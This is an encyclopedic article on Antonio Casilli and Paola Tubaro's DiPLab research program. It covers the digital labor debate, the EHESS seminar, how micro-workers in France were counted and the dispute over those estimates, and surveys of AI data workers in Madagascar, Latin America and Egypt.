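# Antonio Casilli and the founding of DiPLab and the International Network on Digital Labor

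## The study of digital labor and Casilli's seminar at EHESS

Antonio Casilli is an Italian sociologist at Télécom Paris, an engineering school of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. He studies the human work behind digital platforms and artificial intelligence, the subject of his book *En attendant les robots* (2019), which came out in English as *Waiting for Robots* in 2025. Paola Tubaro is an economic sociologist and a research professor at the CNRS, France's national center for scientific research. She uses social network analysis to study communities, markets and organizations. Her current subjects include the AI industry's supply networks and the role of human labor in automation, according to Centre Borelli, a research center near Paris. Casilli's Télécom Paris biography notes that the two had already written together on online privacy and on "pro-ana" communities, which are web communities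 centered on eating disorders.

Casilli co-founded DiPLab (Digital Platform Labor), a research program on platform work. According to Polytechnique Insights, he also co-founded the International Network on Digital Labor (INDL). Before either existed, he ran an open seminar at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a graduate school of social sciences in Paris.

Digital labor is the broadest term in this research. It means work that people do through or for digital technologies, such as paid tasks on a platform. The wide definition also includes the unpaid activity of ordinary users, such as typing out a distorted word to prove to a website that they are human, if a company uses the answer to digitize a book. Micro-work is narrower and consists of short, fragmented online tasks, such as sorting songs into a playlist, that a platform hands out to many people, often for a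 few cents each. Data work is the human work of preparing, labeling, checking or correcting the data and outputs of AI systems, whether on a platform or in an outsourcing firm. An employee who outlines pedestrians in street photographs, so that a car's software can learn to recognize them, does data work. If the firm split the same job into small pieces and posted them on a platform, it would also be micro-work.

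### The argument over users' labor

In 2000, before Facebook existed, the Italian theorist Tiziana Terranova argued in an essay on "free labor" that internet users work for the companies whose services they use. She held that their activity is a source of economic value in the digital economy, and that it is free both because people give it voluntarily and because the companies that benefit do not pay for it. Terranova drew on Italian post-workerism, a current of Marxist thought according to which value is produced in social life at large as well as in the factory.

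Casilli came from the same milieu. In *Digital Labor* (Casilli, 2015), he recalls earning an economics degree at Bocconi University in Milan, spending years among post-workerists, and leaving Italy in 2001. He then set aside the question of labor and began studying the social side of the internet. An interest in trolls, fake accounts and Wikipedia vandals brought him back to labor. Around 2012, when academic bloggers were asking whether Facebook exploited its users, Casilli began to wonder whether bad behavior online might be a kind of labor conflict.

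By then the subject had a regular venue in New York. Trebor Scholz, a professor at the New School, had organized "The Internet as Playground and Factory" in 2009, which Casilli counts as the first conference on digital labor. The proceedings appeared as a book in 2012. A second large conference, "Digital Labor: Sweatshops, Picket Lines, Barricades", followed in November 2014. The change of title reflects how far attention had moved from users at play toward working conditions.

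In France, Casilli and the internet sociologist Dominique Cardon debated the idea in a short book, *Qu'est-ce que le digital labor ?* (2015). Cardon did not accept the term as a description of online participation. Broadly, he argued that people post, comment and share for their own reasons, such as pleasure or recognition, and do not experience this as work. In his view, calling it labor replaces their understanding of what they do with a theorist's economic reading. The dispute reflected a change of mood about the internet. *Du travail à façon de la multitude au coopérativisme* (Beraud, 2017) introduces the subject with Cardon's remark that the internet used to be nice and no longer is.

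Casilli's chapter criticizes two decades of writing about sharing, gifts and participation, by Yochai Benkler, Howard Rheingold and others, that celebrates amateurs, fans and hackers. It does not criticize Cardon by name. Casilli argues that users' activity is labor because it meets three criteria, none of which depends on what users feel. The activity produces value, which the platform's owners appropriate. A contract governs it, in the form of the terms of use. The platform also measures it, with indicators of popularity, reputation or status. By these criteria, sharing a photo or writing a post is labor, and so is simply logging in.

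Casilli's most persuasive evidence is a comparison between Amazon Mechanical Turk and Google's reCAPTCHA. On Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for micro-work, people carry out simple tasks for anything from a few cents to a few dollars. reCAPTCHA, the test that asks website visitors to prove they are human, had them decipher words for Google Books, read house numbers for Street View and match images to calibrate computer vision. Casilli argues that this is the same kind of work, except that Google doesn't pay for it. If other people are paid for a task, that is a good reason to call it labor, whatever the person doing it has in mind. The argument is weaker for the broadest part of his definition. Casilli treats simply being online as the model case of digital labor, and it is hard to name a paid job that consists only of that.

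To address users' enjoyment of social media, Casilli drew on the Israeli scholar Eran Fisher, who had argued that these platforms combine a high degree of exploitation with a low degree of alienation. Users generate a great deal of value while staying in touch with their friends and interests. If Fisher is right, users' contentment proves little about whether they are exploited.

Casilli also opposed a proposal by Jaron Lanier, the virtual-reality pioneer, that platforms pay users a tiny royalty for every contribution. He thought this unreasonable because it would turn personal data into private property, even though their value comes from a community of users. He preferred a basic income, and saw a related idea in a 2013 report for the French finance ministry. The report suggested taxing a digital company in any country where it systematically tracks internet users.

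A 2019 review of *En attendant les robots* in La Vie des idées, a French online journal, described the book's central part as a continuation of the debate with Cardon over whether digital labor is a useful concept. The reviewer gave the example of the cash machine, which eliminated only part of the bank teller's work and passed the rest to the customer. Cardon's objection has much less force against paid micro-work, because people who work for money usually know that they are working. Casilli and Tubaro set out to count these paid workers in DiPLab's first study.

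### From a course on the body to an open seminar

Casilli's teaching at EHESS began with the body and information technology rather than labor. His 2010–11 course was called "Corps et TIC", and *IIAC* (Friedmann, Peyrière and colleagues, 2012), an entry in the school's yearbook, reports that he taught every session himself that year. The first session dealt with computer viruses and "viral" marketing through a late-1980s cybercrime case known as the AIDS diskette. Later sessions covered cyborgs, avatars, online health, self-presentation on social networks and internet pornography.

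The course was unusually public for its time. Casilli posted all the readings, his slides and summaries of the sessions on his website for free download, and students and researchers in the room reported on the discussion live from a dedicated Twitter account. He had also posted the guest speakers' slides from a session on digital cities in an earlier EHESS seminar, "Transdisciplinarité et numérique".

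By November 2012 the seminar had the name it would keep, "Étudier les cultures du numérique" (Studying Digital Cultures). Casilli opened that year with a talk disputing the idea that social media had ended privacy. Tubaro, one of the guests who followed, spoke in May 2013 on eating disorders and social networks, according to Casilli's website. Anyone could attend after filling in a form, and live commentary continued under the Twitter hashtag #ecnEHESS.

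Sources disagree about when the seminar began. Canal-U, a French academic video platform, gives 2009, while Télécom Paris and the Nexa Center for Internet & Society in Turin, where Casilli is a fellow, give 2007. Casilli's own statements also differ slightly. In an announcement for 2017–18 he wrote that the seminar had existed for ten years, which points to 2007, but he called 2018–19 the eleventh consecutive year, which would make 2008–09 the first. The change of names probably explains some of the disagreement, since any count that starts before 2011 has to include teaching under other titles.

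### Labor researchers in Paris

Labor entered the seminar's program through the subject of trolls. In November 2014, Casilli held a session called "Portrait du troll en travailleur révolté" ("Portrait of the troll as a worker in revolt"). The idea, which he took up again in the 2015 book, was that if taking part online is work, disrupting it can be a form of sabotage.

The seminar focused most closely on labor in the next academic year, 2015–16. Five of its eight sessions had digital labor, micro-work or work in their titles. Casilli and the sociologist Sébastien Broca began with digital labor and capitalism. Yann Moulier-Boutang spoke on cognitive capitalism, Jérôme Denis and Karën Fort spoke on micro-work and the "little hands" who do it, and the last session, in June, was about work in video games. The other three sessions covered the related topics of the price of a click, the sharing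 of value on platforms, and platform cooperatives.

Scholz, who organized the New School conferences, presented that last topic. Casilli brought him to Paris on 7 December 2015 for a three-hour session in English. The discussant was Tubaro, who then worked at a CNRS computer science laboratory and would later found DiPLab with Casilli. Scholz thought that trying to reverse the spread of contingent work was futile, and he found it hard to imagine most people returning to a forty-hour week. He proposed instead that workers and cities should own platforms themselves, and offered ten principles for such "platform cooperativism", drawn from five types of platform. Tubaro wrote a commentary on her blog.

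On 20 February 2017 the seminar's speakers were Karen Gregory of the University of Edinburgh and Mark Graham of the University of Oxford, whom Casilli introduced as two of the most important young researchers on digital labor in Europe. Gregory distinguished three phases of digital labor, each with its own understanding of exploitation and its own methods of data collection and surveillance. Graham spoke about the global market for outsourced digital work. He argued that it becomes rational for workers to exploit one another when they think of themselves as individual entrepreneurs, but that the work happens in real places, and mapping those places can also help researchers find where workers might organize. Gregory and Graham had also come for a workshop the next day, which launched the European Network on Digital Labour (ENDL), the first form of INDL.

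The same announcement listed a talk by Mary Gray of Microsoft Research, "Behind the API: Work in On-Demand Digital Labor Markets", for 10 April 2017. An API is an interface that lets one piece of software send requests to another, and on a micro-work platform those requests can be passed to a person to carry out.

The program for the following year shows that Casilli's seminar was about digital cultures more broadly, not only labor, as these names might suggest. Casilli's *Programma 2017/18 seminario 'Studiare le culture del digitale' (EHESS, Parigi)*, written in Italian, invites "students, researchers, activists and citizens" to talks in English and French.

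| Date | Speaker | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2017 | Antonio Casilli | Platforms, digital labor and the "temptation to automate" |
| 4 December 2017 | Bernie Hogan | Big data, privacy and the ideology of machine learning |
| 8 January 2018 | Olivier Ertzscheid | Platforms as governments |
| 12 February 2018 | Jean-Gabriel Ganascia | Transhumanist myths and AI research |
| 12 March 2018 | Yves Citton | How to think about digital media |
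| 28 March 2018 | Gabriella Coleman | Anonymous and the tactic of hacking and leaking |
| 9 April 2018 | Payal Arora and Edgar Mbanza | The "ludic underclass" in the digital age |
| 14 May 2018 | Marie Bergström | Dating platforms |
| 11 June 2018 | Juan Carlos De Martin | The university after the digital revolution |

Only one of the nine titles mentions digital labor, and Casilli gave that talk himself. The seminar covered digital culture in general. One year was almost entirely about labor, but in the others labor appeared on the program alongside hackers, privacy and online dating.

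The same goes for some of the speakers one would associate with labor. Jen Schradie, a sociologist at Sciences Po and a co-founder of ENDL, came in early 2019 to present her book *The Revolution That Wasn't*. She argued that online political activism demands more of working-class groups than it seems to, and that well-funded, hierarchical organizations gain the most from it. *L'activisme numérique favorise-t-il les droites* (Casilli, 2019) dates her talk to 21 March in the heading and 21 February in the text. March is more likely, because Casilli's website lists Tubaro and Étienne Ollion for 21 February, speaking on what big data and AI do to the social sciences. Their session was the second open session of the year, and Schradie's was the third.

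During the pandemic the seminar moved online. In spring 2021 Casilli ran it as a webinar with the Gaîté Lyrique, a Paris arts venue, which streamed the sessions on its own site, YouTube and Facebook. Each guest had an artist as discussant. According to Casilli's announcement, the philosopher Shannon Vallor spoke on 20 May about the "moral debt" of technology, with Sam Lavigne responding. The guest on 17 June was Lilly Irani of the University of California, San Diego, one of the first researchers to study micro-work and a co-founder of Turkopticon, an organization that campaigns for digital workers. According to Casilli (2021), she asked how people can gain political control over digital infrastructure and discussed two cases, a dispute over "smart city" equipment in San Diego and Mechanical Turk workers' efforts to change their conditions. Her discussant was Elisa Giardina Papa, an artist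 whose subjects include gender and work.

Irani's session closed the 2020–21 academic year. Casilli's website lists no later session, and no program for 2021–22 or 2022–23 has been found. This is weak evidence that the seminar stopped, because the list also omits sessions that Casilli did announce, including Vallor's and the one with Graham and Gregory. His Télécom Paris biography still lists the seminar as ongoing, but it is undated.

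## DiPLab's first study: counting micro-workers in France

DiPLab began as a study of France alone, and one of its first aims was to find out how many people there did micro-work. The research seems to have started in 2017. Casilli and Tubaro (2024), in *Temps, Genre et Micro-travail*, date it to 2017–19 and place it within Organizing Platform Labor, a project that the trade union confederation Force Ouvrière had launched with IRES, an institute for economic and social research.

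The union Force Ouvrière paid for part of the work. *En la trastienda de la inteligencia artificial* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2019) lists the other main funders as France Stratégie, a service of the prime minister's office, and MSH Paris-Saclay, a social science center that funded the study through its 2017 call for projects. In *How many people microwork in France?*, Le Ludec, Tubaro and Casilli (2019) also thank the computer science institute Inria for funding, and Wirk for logistical and financial help with the survey. Wirk, formerly called Foule Factory ("crowd factory"), is the platform whose workers they surveyed.

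Casilli and Tubaro led a team of ten. Seven people signed the main report, *Micro-work in France. Behind Automation, New Forms of Precarious Labour?*, which came out on 24 May 2019. The two leaders signed it with Clément Le Ludec of MSH Paris-Saclay, Marion Coville of the University of Nantes, Maxime Besenval and Touhfat Mouhtare of EHESS, and Elinor Wahal of Télécom Paris.

The team identified 23 micro-work platforms operating in France. Between May and July 2018 it posted a questionnaire on Foule Factory as a paid task and received 1,000 responses, 908 of them usable. It also held 92 interviews, 73 of them with micro-workers, and analyzed about 153,000 messages from a forum on earning money online.

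### Why ordinary statistics miss micro-workers

Labor force surveys tend to miss micro-work because they mostly ask about a person's main job, and micro-work is usually a sideline. They also assume that anyone who reports paid work does it fairly regularly. Tubaro, Le Ludec and Casilli (2020), in *Counting ‘micro-workers’*, add that many people don't report short, game-like tasks because they don't recognize them as work. Tax records also miss most micro-workers, who earn too little to reach the thresholds.

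Special surveys of platform work do better, but they rarely isolate micro-work. One European survey from 2017 implies about 900,000 micro-workers in France, while the 2018 Eurobarometer suggests about 300,000 people in roughly comparable activities. DiPLab's researchers instead started with the platforms' membership figures and tried to reduce them to a realistic level.

### From 11 million accounts to 266,126 people

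Le Ludec and colleagues chose seven platforms for the count: Amazon Mechanical Turk, Microworkers, Clickworker, ClixSense, Appen, Foule Factory and Ferpection. They left out sites for skilled freelancers and phone apps that send people to do tasks such as photographing supermarket shelves. Together the seven platforms claimed 11,015,829 registered users worldwide. Platforms have a reason to keep such numbers high, since a large crowd attracts clients, and few platforms remove people who have stopped working.

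The platforms did not say how many of these users lived in France, so the researchers estimated the number from web traffic. SimilarWeb, a company that measures website audiences, reported how many different people visited each platform's pages for workers in a month and how many of them were in France. For Ferpection, 8,116 of the 28,064 monthly visitors, or about 29%, were in France. Applying that share to its 50,000 registered users gave an estimate of 14,460 in France.

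They did the same for most of the other platforms. Foule Factory accepts only residents of France, so they counted all 50,000 of its users. For Mechanical Turk, they relied on an American survey. The total was 319,096 French registrations. ClixSense accounted for 130,900 of these, about two-fifths, so much of the result depends on one company's claim to have seven million members.

Some people register with several platforms, so the researchers reduced their total by 16.6%, the share of respondents in the Foule Factory survey who did so. This left 266,126 people. The correction is slightly odd, because the same respondents used 1.27 platforms each on average, and dividing the total by 1.27 would give about 251,000. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

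Web traffic also gave a separate estimate of activity. The seven platforms had 62,754 French visitors in an average month in summer 2018, or 52,337 people after the same reduction.

### Capture-recapture

The remaining estimate used a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. For example, a researcher might want to know how many people use a swimming pool. One Saturday she stamps the membership cards of 50 swimmers. Two weeks later she checks the cards of 40 swimmers and finds her stamp on 10. Since a quarter of these cards have the stamp, the first 50 swimmers are probably about a quarter of all users, so the pool has roughly 200 users.

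If n₁ people are in the first group, n₂ are in the second and m are in both, the estimated population is N = n₁n₂/m. The formula assumes that nobody joins or leaves the population between the two samples and that everyone is equally likely to appear in each one.

DiPLab sent its questionnaire in two waves, 23 days apart, for practical reasons. The first brought 505 valid responses and the second 492, and 89 people answered both times. This gives an estimate of 505 × 492 / 89, or about 2,792 workers on Foule Factory, only 5.6% of the 50,000 it advertised. The platform's managers had told the researchers that they could mobilize up to 3,000 people over two months, which is close to this estimate.

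The method's weak point is its assumption that everyone has an equal chance of being observed. If a few keen swimmers come to the pool every day, the researcher will meet them on both Saturdays, and her estimate will be too low. A corrected formula multiplies N by 1 + Var(a)/E(a)², where a is a person's propensity to take on tasks, E(a) its average and Var(a) its variance, so the correction is larger when people work more unevenly.

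Le Ludec and colleagues tried two versions. When they used the number of tasks respondents had done in the previous month as a stand-in for *a*, they estimated 6,531 workers, close to the 6,958 monthly visitors that SimilarWeb had counted. When they used values from a study of Mechanical Turk, they estimated 34,166. Estimates from one survey could thus differ by a factor of twelve, depending on the assumptions made about the workers.

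For their low national estimate, they took the uncorrected 5.6%, applied it to all French registrations and removed the duplicates. The result was 14,903.

| Estimate | Basis | Description in 2019 | Description in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,903 | Capture-recapture on Foule Factory, extended to the other platforms | "Very active", at least weekly | About 15,000, speculative |
| 52,337 | French visitors to workers' pages | "Routine", at least monthly | About 50,000 "regular" workers |
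| 266,126 | Registrations attributed to France | "Casual", less than monthly | About 260,000 registered people |

The three numbers come from different methods, so one can neither add them up nor treat the smaller groups as parts of the larger ones. Tubaro and colleagues explicitly reject treating the groups as nested in the 2020 paper.

### Who the workers were

The May 2019 report described who the micro-workers were, and the team presented it at a conference that June. In DiPLab's accompanying announcement, *Yes but who are the persons who micro-work to make France's AI possible?*, Casilli wrote that 56% of respondents were women, 63% were between 25 and 44, and 43.5% had at least a bachelor's degree. They earned an average of 21 euros a month from micro-work, and more than 22% lived below the poverty line.

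For most workers, micro-work supplemented other income. Half worked less than three hours a week for the platform, according to Casilli and colleagues, though a minority worked 20 to 60 hours. When asked why they did it, 45% gave money as their main reason.

The report focused particularly on women with families. Among respondents, 55% of women and 39% of men had children, and 32% of women and 11% of men worked part-time in their other job. Women with a job spent 14.2 hours a week on housework, compared with 8.7 hours for men with a job. These women did micro-work in addition to their job and their work at home.

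Most workers did not know which company they were working for, or why it wanted the task done. One young woman had to cut out pictures of food. She could not see the point of drawing a line around a tomato, since everyone can recognize one.

These findings represent Foule Factory's workers better than French micro-workers in general. A separate study found that 74% of French respondents on Mechanical Turk were men. People who are often online are also more likely to see and answer a questionnaire.

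### The dispute over 250,000

In February 2019, *Le Monde* ran a headline announcing that France had more than 250,000 micro-workers, and other news outlets repeated the number. On 20 March, Barraud de Lagerie, Gros and Sigalo Santos, who had studied the same platform, published a reply, *Emportés par la foule* (2019). They agreed that micro-work deserved attention but thought the figure was greatly exaggerated.

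Their main objection was that 250,000 is a count of registrations. It includes people who opened an account, looked around and never came back, who are not even occasional workers. The critics were right on this point. Le Ludec and colleagues had themselves warned that registrations inflate platforms' numbers, but still used them to estimate "casual" micro-workers. DiPLab's May 2019 announcement, published two months after the critique, still referred to more than 250,000 "casual" workers. The 2020 paper does not cite the critics, but it drops the word "casual" and refers to registered people.

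The critics also doubted the web traffic figures. Someone who uses two devices may count as two visitors, and a visitor may not do any work. Le Ludec and colleagues had argued that visits, which averaged almost 27 minutes on Foule Factory, were too long for mere onlookers. The critics pointed out that a few people who stay connected all day can raise the average and hide many brief visits. Tubaro and colleagues answer the double-counting objection reasonably well. They note that SimilarWeb follows panel members through an app and that most survey respondents always connected in the same way. They also note that the pages show very little to anyone who has not logged in. But they still rely on average visit length, so the critics' point about long visits stands. The figure of 50,000 is best read as a rough estimate of how many people connect, including some who find nothing to do.

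The critics argued that capture-recapture estimates the number of all people present on a platform during the period, not only its most active members. They added that DiPLab had told people to answer only once, which would have reduced the number of repeat respondents and pushed the estimate up. Tubaro and colleagues maintain that the method is more likely to capture keen workers, so its result can roughly represent the "very active". Both arguments are sound, but they support opposite conclusions.

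The two surveys also found different levels of activity. In DiPLab's, 90% of respondents looked for tasks at least once a week. In the critics' survey, on the same platform in the same summer, a third connected several times a week or more, a third several times a month, and the rest less often. Even if everyone in the middle group connected weekly, the share connecting at least once a week would be two-thirds.

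The critics' strongest evidence was how long their survey took. On 2 July 2018 they posted a five-minute questionnaire on Foule Factory, paying 1.50 euros, and ordered 1,000 responses. They received 305 in the first day and 559 in the first week, but it took 64 days to reach 1,006. The task was among the best paid on the site and often the only one available, so the survey should have filled quickly if tens of thousands of people had been working there. Taking into account summer holidays and the managers' estimate, the critics estimated that the platform really had 1,000 to 3,000 workers.

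They provisionally accepted 15,000 as the total number of people in France who use these platforms at least occasionally. DiPLab had given almost the same number for the most active group alone. Tubaro and colleagues later called the 15,000 estimate speculative, because it relies on the assumption that every platform has the same ratio of active to registered workers as Foule Factory.

Le Ludec and colleagues had compared their estimates with the numbers of other platform workers in France, about 14,000 Uber drivers and 9,300 Deliveroo couriers. The critics' final objection was that the two kinds of work are too different to compare. Nearly half of the critics' respondents spent at most a few minutes a month on micro-tasks, and two-thirds earned less than 5 euros. The 2020 paper does not repeat the comparison, and says that its 260,000 people might be equivalent to very few full-time jobs.

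The large number is still a fair rough estimate of how many people in France had signed up. Tubaro and colleagues argue that this matters in itself because platforms can advertise these people to clients, call on them when demand peaks, and use the plentiful supply of labor to keep pay low. One man they interviewed had given up, then started again after a reminder email. The argument depends on how many others would come back. Nobody has measured this, but the critics think most would not.

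The number does not show that 250,000 people in France were doing micro-work. Nor can it be combined with the average income of 21 euros a month, which comes from people active enough to answer a survey. *De la foule à la première ligne* (Barraud de Lagerie, Gros and Sigalo-Santos, 2023) points out that the DiPLab report itself warned on page 70 against comparing these two populations. It also cites an international estimate that only 4% of people registered on such platforms had worked in the previous month. In France that would be about 10,000 people, which is much closer to the critics' view.

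Their article also complicates the debate between Casilli and Cardon, because few of the people they surveyed regarded micro-work as real work, even though it was paid. Those who spent more time on it were more likely to consider it real work.

All of these estimates describe 2018, and no newer headcount for France seems to exist. In a 2024 report based on a survey of 804 people in nine European countries, Casilli and Tubaro found that participation seemed lower in France than in Portugal, Italy or Germany, but they did not quantify it. The market has also changed since 2018. They cite an estimate of about 1,000 platforms in France in 2022, though the count of 23 was made with a different method.

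### Trainers, verifiers and imitators

DiPLab's interviews and other qualitative material also helped to show what micro-workers do for AI. In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) distinguish three functions, which they treat as poles, so a given task can fall between them.

Trainers prepare the data that a system learns from. On Foule Factory, for example, people recorded a few sentences in French to help train voice assistants. The task took about a minute and paid 20 cents.

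Verifiers check what an existing system produces and correct its mistakes. A worker might judge whether a search engine's results match what the user was looking for. Companies may need this work after training is over, for as long as the system is in use.

Imitators do work that a company then sells as artificial intelligence. Foule Factory's own business comes close to this. Under the Wirk brand, it offered companies 400 applications to "automate" their office tasks. Micro-workers did much of the work behind many of them, according to Casilli and colleagues, and clients could believe they were buying software.

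The classification has stayed in use longer than the headcount. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* has 214 citations in Scopus, according to the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. *Making Data* (2024), a paper on data workers in Brazil, uses the same three categories.

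## DiPLab beyond France: research partners, unions and lawmakers

While studying micro-workers in France, DiPLab's researchers found that many French technology companies also looked for data workers abroad. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *Where does AI come from?*, report that these companies mostly turned to poorer French-speaking countries with old commercial and cultural ties to France. The team extended its research there, and its study of France became a program covering several countries, often with local partners.

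Much of this research took place within HUSH ("The Human Supply Chain behind Smart Technologies"), a project that Casilli coordinated. The French National Research Agency (ANR) gave it 348,300 euros. It began in December 2019 and was to last 42 months. According to ANR's *The HUman Supply cHain behind smart technologies*, the project was to study both the European companies that buy data work and the workers and intermediaries abroad who supply it.

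To study the buyers of micro-work, the team worked with the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the German economic research institute ZEW. In 2021, 3,323 small and medium-sized companies in France and 786 in Germany answered a questionnaire. *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* (Miceli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) reports that three in five French companies had heard of micro-work platforms, but fewer than one in five used them. In Germany, three in four had heard of them and one in ten used them. These figures cover only companies that sign up with a platform or hire an outsourcing firm themselves, and leave out those that may be paying for micro-work unknowingly when they buy ready-made AI software.

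### Annotation in Madagascar

Madagascar is a former French colony where about a quarter of the population speaks French. Its companies were already selling customer support and data entry to French clients. Between 2020 and 2022, DiPLab's researchers collected 294 questionnaires from data workers there, interviewed 215 people (180 of them workers), and observed four data companies in the capital, Antananarivo.

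In *The problem with annotation* (2023), Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli reconstructed the whole chain of production behind commercial AI, using examples such as a checkout terminal and an algorithm that detects shoplifters. They concluded that commercial AI moves labor to poorer countries, lengthening the chain of outsourcing, rather than displacing employment by automating service jobs. Such fieldwork can show that people in Antananarivo do some of the work behind products sold as automatic. Showing whether those products also eliminate jobs in French shops would require evidence from the shops.

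Poor internet access prevents many people in Madagascar from working at home, so small companies hire them and provide the equipment. In *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues report that nine in ten of these employees were under 35 and three-quarters had a higher education degree. Most had better wages and social protection than people in the informal sector, but about half their pay was a performance bonus. French clients controlled the work closely and left few management jobs for local people. They could treat the workers almost like employees without an employer's obligations under French law.

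Research on content moderation has found a similar direction of trade across Africa. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) identifies operations in 43 countries, involving 17 major firms that mostly serve North American and European clients.

### The partnership with LATRAPS in Brazil

In Brazil, DiPLab worked with LATRAPS, a laboratory at Minas Gerais State University that studies work and health. Its coordinator, the psychologist Matheus Viana Braz, published the report *Microwork in Brazil* with Tubaro and Casilli in 2023.

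The partners do not specify who did what, but each side's contribution is fairly clear. DiPLab had a questionnaire it had already used in Spanish-speaking Latin America, which the team translated into Portuguese and adapted slightly. Viana Braz knew the Brazilian market and had published a study of it in 2021. The Minas Gerais research foundation, FAPEMIG, helped fund the fieldwork through a program with his university. The researchers first observed more than 20 online groups of data workers and interviewed 15 people. In January 2023 they posted the questionnaire as a task on the platform Microworkers and received 477 complete responses.

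In *Who trains the data for Artificial Intelligence in Brazil?*, Casilli reports that the team found 54 micro-work platforms operating in the country, some of them "click farms" that sell followers and likes. Respondents earned an average of $1.80 an hour, and a third had no other paid work. One task was to photograph animal droppings at home so that robot vacuum cleaners could be trained to avoid them. Workers considered moderating violent and pornographic content the worst job.

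The newspapers *Folha de S.Paulo* and *O Globo* covered the study. Repórter Brasil also covered it, reporting that platforms offered as little as 20 reais for tasks including impersonating medical professionals.

The partnership continued after the report. On 26 February 2024, Viana Braz and Casilli held a day-long webinar in English and Portuguese on collective action by platform workers in South America and Europe. Casilli's announcement, *#DiPLab 2024 webinar on platform workers' mobilization* (2024), lists six speakers, including the two organizers. Ludmila Costhek Abílio of the University of São Paulo was to speak on informal work, Jonas Valente of the Oxford Internet Institute on workers' associations, and Baptiste Delmas of Université Paris 1 on how far the law can help workers who organize. Viana Braz also co-authored DiPLab's international comparisons.

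### Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela

*The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) compares the Brazilian results with those from Argentina and Venezuela. Two of its authors, Mariana Fernández Massi and Julieta Longo, work for Argentina's national research council.

The team recruited respondents by offering the questionnaire as a paid task. It began with a Spanish version on the platform Microworkers in December 2020 and added Clickworker in 2022. The questionnaire had more than 100 questions about people's families, education, jobs, income, internet use and data work. Follow-up interviews lasted about 45 minutes.

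| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| Aged 18–34 | 71% | 71% | 68% |
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Data work is the main source of income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| More than 20 data tasks a month | 19% | 11% | 51% |
| Earnings go on necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 |

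In all three countries, most data workers were young, and many were highly educated. They had to work in a second language and adjust to the business hours of clients abroad. They also had trouble converting their online earnings into local currency, while workers in the United States can send theirs to a bank account.

Data work attracted people in Argentina because it paid in dollars. Inflation was eroding wages, and in 2022 a dollar bought about twice as many pesos on parallel markets as at the official rate. Most respondents used data work to supplement their income, and over half saved what they earned.

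In Venezuela, where the average wage was $138 a month, even badly paid online tasks were worth doing as a full-time job. Many respondents had degrees in engineering or computing but spent their days on repetitive tasks, which Tubaro and colleagues call a "virtual brain drain". Some disguised their location to get better-paid tasks open to workers in neighboring countries.

Brazil's data workers were more often women, many of whom had children and no stable job. Almost 40% of the women relied on data work as their main source of income, compared with 24% of the men.

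The researchers argue that an economic crisis pushes educated people with computing and financial skills onto the platforms, while in a more stable but very unequal country the work falls to disadvantaged groups. A second round of questions in 2022 gives this some support. Many of the original respondents across Latin America had stopped working on the platforms, but turnover was lower in Argentina and Venezuela, where the economic trouble had continued. Still, three countries are too few to test the explanation properly.

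The samples have other limits. Nobody knows the full population of data workers, so the survey cannot show how many there are, or whether 64% of all those in Brazil are women. The Brazilian answers also came later than most of the others, and from only one platform. Average earnings are particularly easy to misread. Brazil's average is the highest because a few people earned much more than the rest, even though 81% of its respondents did fewer than ten tasks a month.

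### Inequality between countries

The 2024 study by Casilli and colleagues compares digital labor in Venezuela, Brazil, Madagascar and France. In Venezuela and Madagascar, the two poorer countries, educated young men did most of the work and often lived on it. In Brazil and France, the work more often provided extra income for disadvantaged people, especially women with children. Argentina does not fit this pattern, because most of its respondents were men even though its income per person is higher than Brazil's. The state of the local economy may therefore matter more than how rich a country is.

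The same study maps the main international flows of data work: from South and Southeast Asia to Europe and the United States, from Africa to Europe (partly through intermediaries in Morocco and Tunisia), and from Latin America to North America. Many of these routes follow former colonial ties, but Latin America now supplies the United States more than it supplies Spain or Portugal, and some African work goes to China. The map, which combines DiPLab's findings with earlier research, shows the direction of the flows but not their size.

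Myriam Raymond of the University of Angers led DiPLab's latest country study, on Egypt, which DiPLab dates 2025–26. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) draws on 639 complete survey responses, collected in Arabic through Microworkers and Clickworker in 2024, and ten later online focus groups. About three-quarters of the workers were men. Workers averaged $59 a month, less than half the minimum wage, but worked only about 12 hours a week. Their hourly pay of $1.22 was slightly above the report's figure for the national average.

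The report argues that hourly rates have not changed since 2018, but it compares the Egyptian rate with an ILO average of $4.43 for developing countries, which would mean a steep fall. Tubaro and colleagues cite the ILO's 2018 average for Africa, $1.33, which is a better comparison and does suggest stagnation.

Workers had trouble getting paid. One worker described waiting 39 days for Clickworker to release money to PayPal, and 120 respondents used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to bring their earnings home. Raymond and colleagues recommend better access to banking, simpler registration for workers and official statistics that count them. Egypt's 2025 labor law does not explicitly recognize platform work.

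### A union study of women's micro-work

Force Ouvrière and IRES, which had supported DiPLab's first study, also funded one on women's micro-work in Europe. For the November 2024 report, Casilli and Tubaro surveyed people on Prolific, a British platform that serves academic researchers and AI developers. Women made up 42% of the respondents, compared with 56% in the French survey of 2018. According to the report, the share was lower because tasks have become longer and more complex and now require a computer, which makes them harder to combine with a job and childcare.

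This may be right, but some of the change could come from differences between the samples. The 2018 survey covered only residents of France, who made up 11% of the respondents on Prolific.

Women were still in a weaker position in the labor market, with 36% working part-time compared with 25% of men. Both sexes lost much time looking for tasks. Many checked the platforms several times a day, but their paid work took only about 45 to 48 minutes. Casilli and Tubaro suggest that unions push for a guaranteed minimum payment, for waiting time to count as working time, and for certificates that would let workers prove their skills elsewhere. There is no public record of Force Ouvrière winning an agreement on these points.

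### Brussels and the platform directive

DiPLab's main contact with European lawmakers came through EnCOre, a project it ran with the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and the DAIR Institute. The Left, a political group in the European Parliament, funded the project. Miceli and colleagues surveyed 577 micro-workers in nine countries and found that three-quarters earned less than 50 euros a month. The union report reuses some of these data, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

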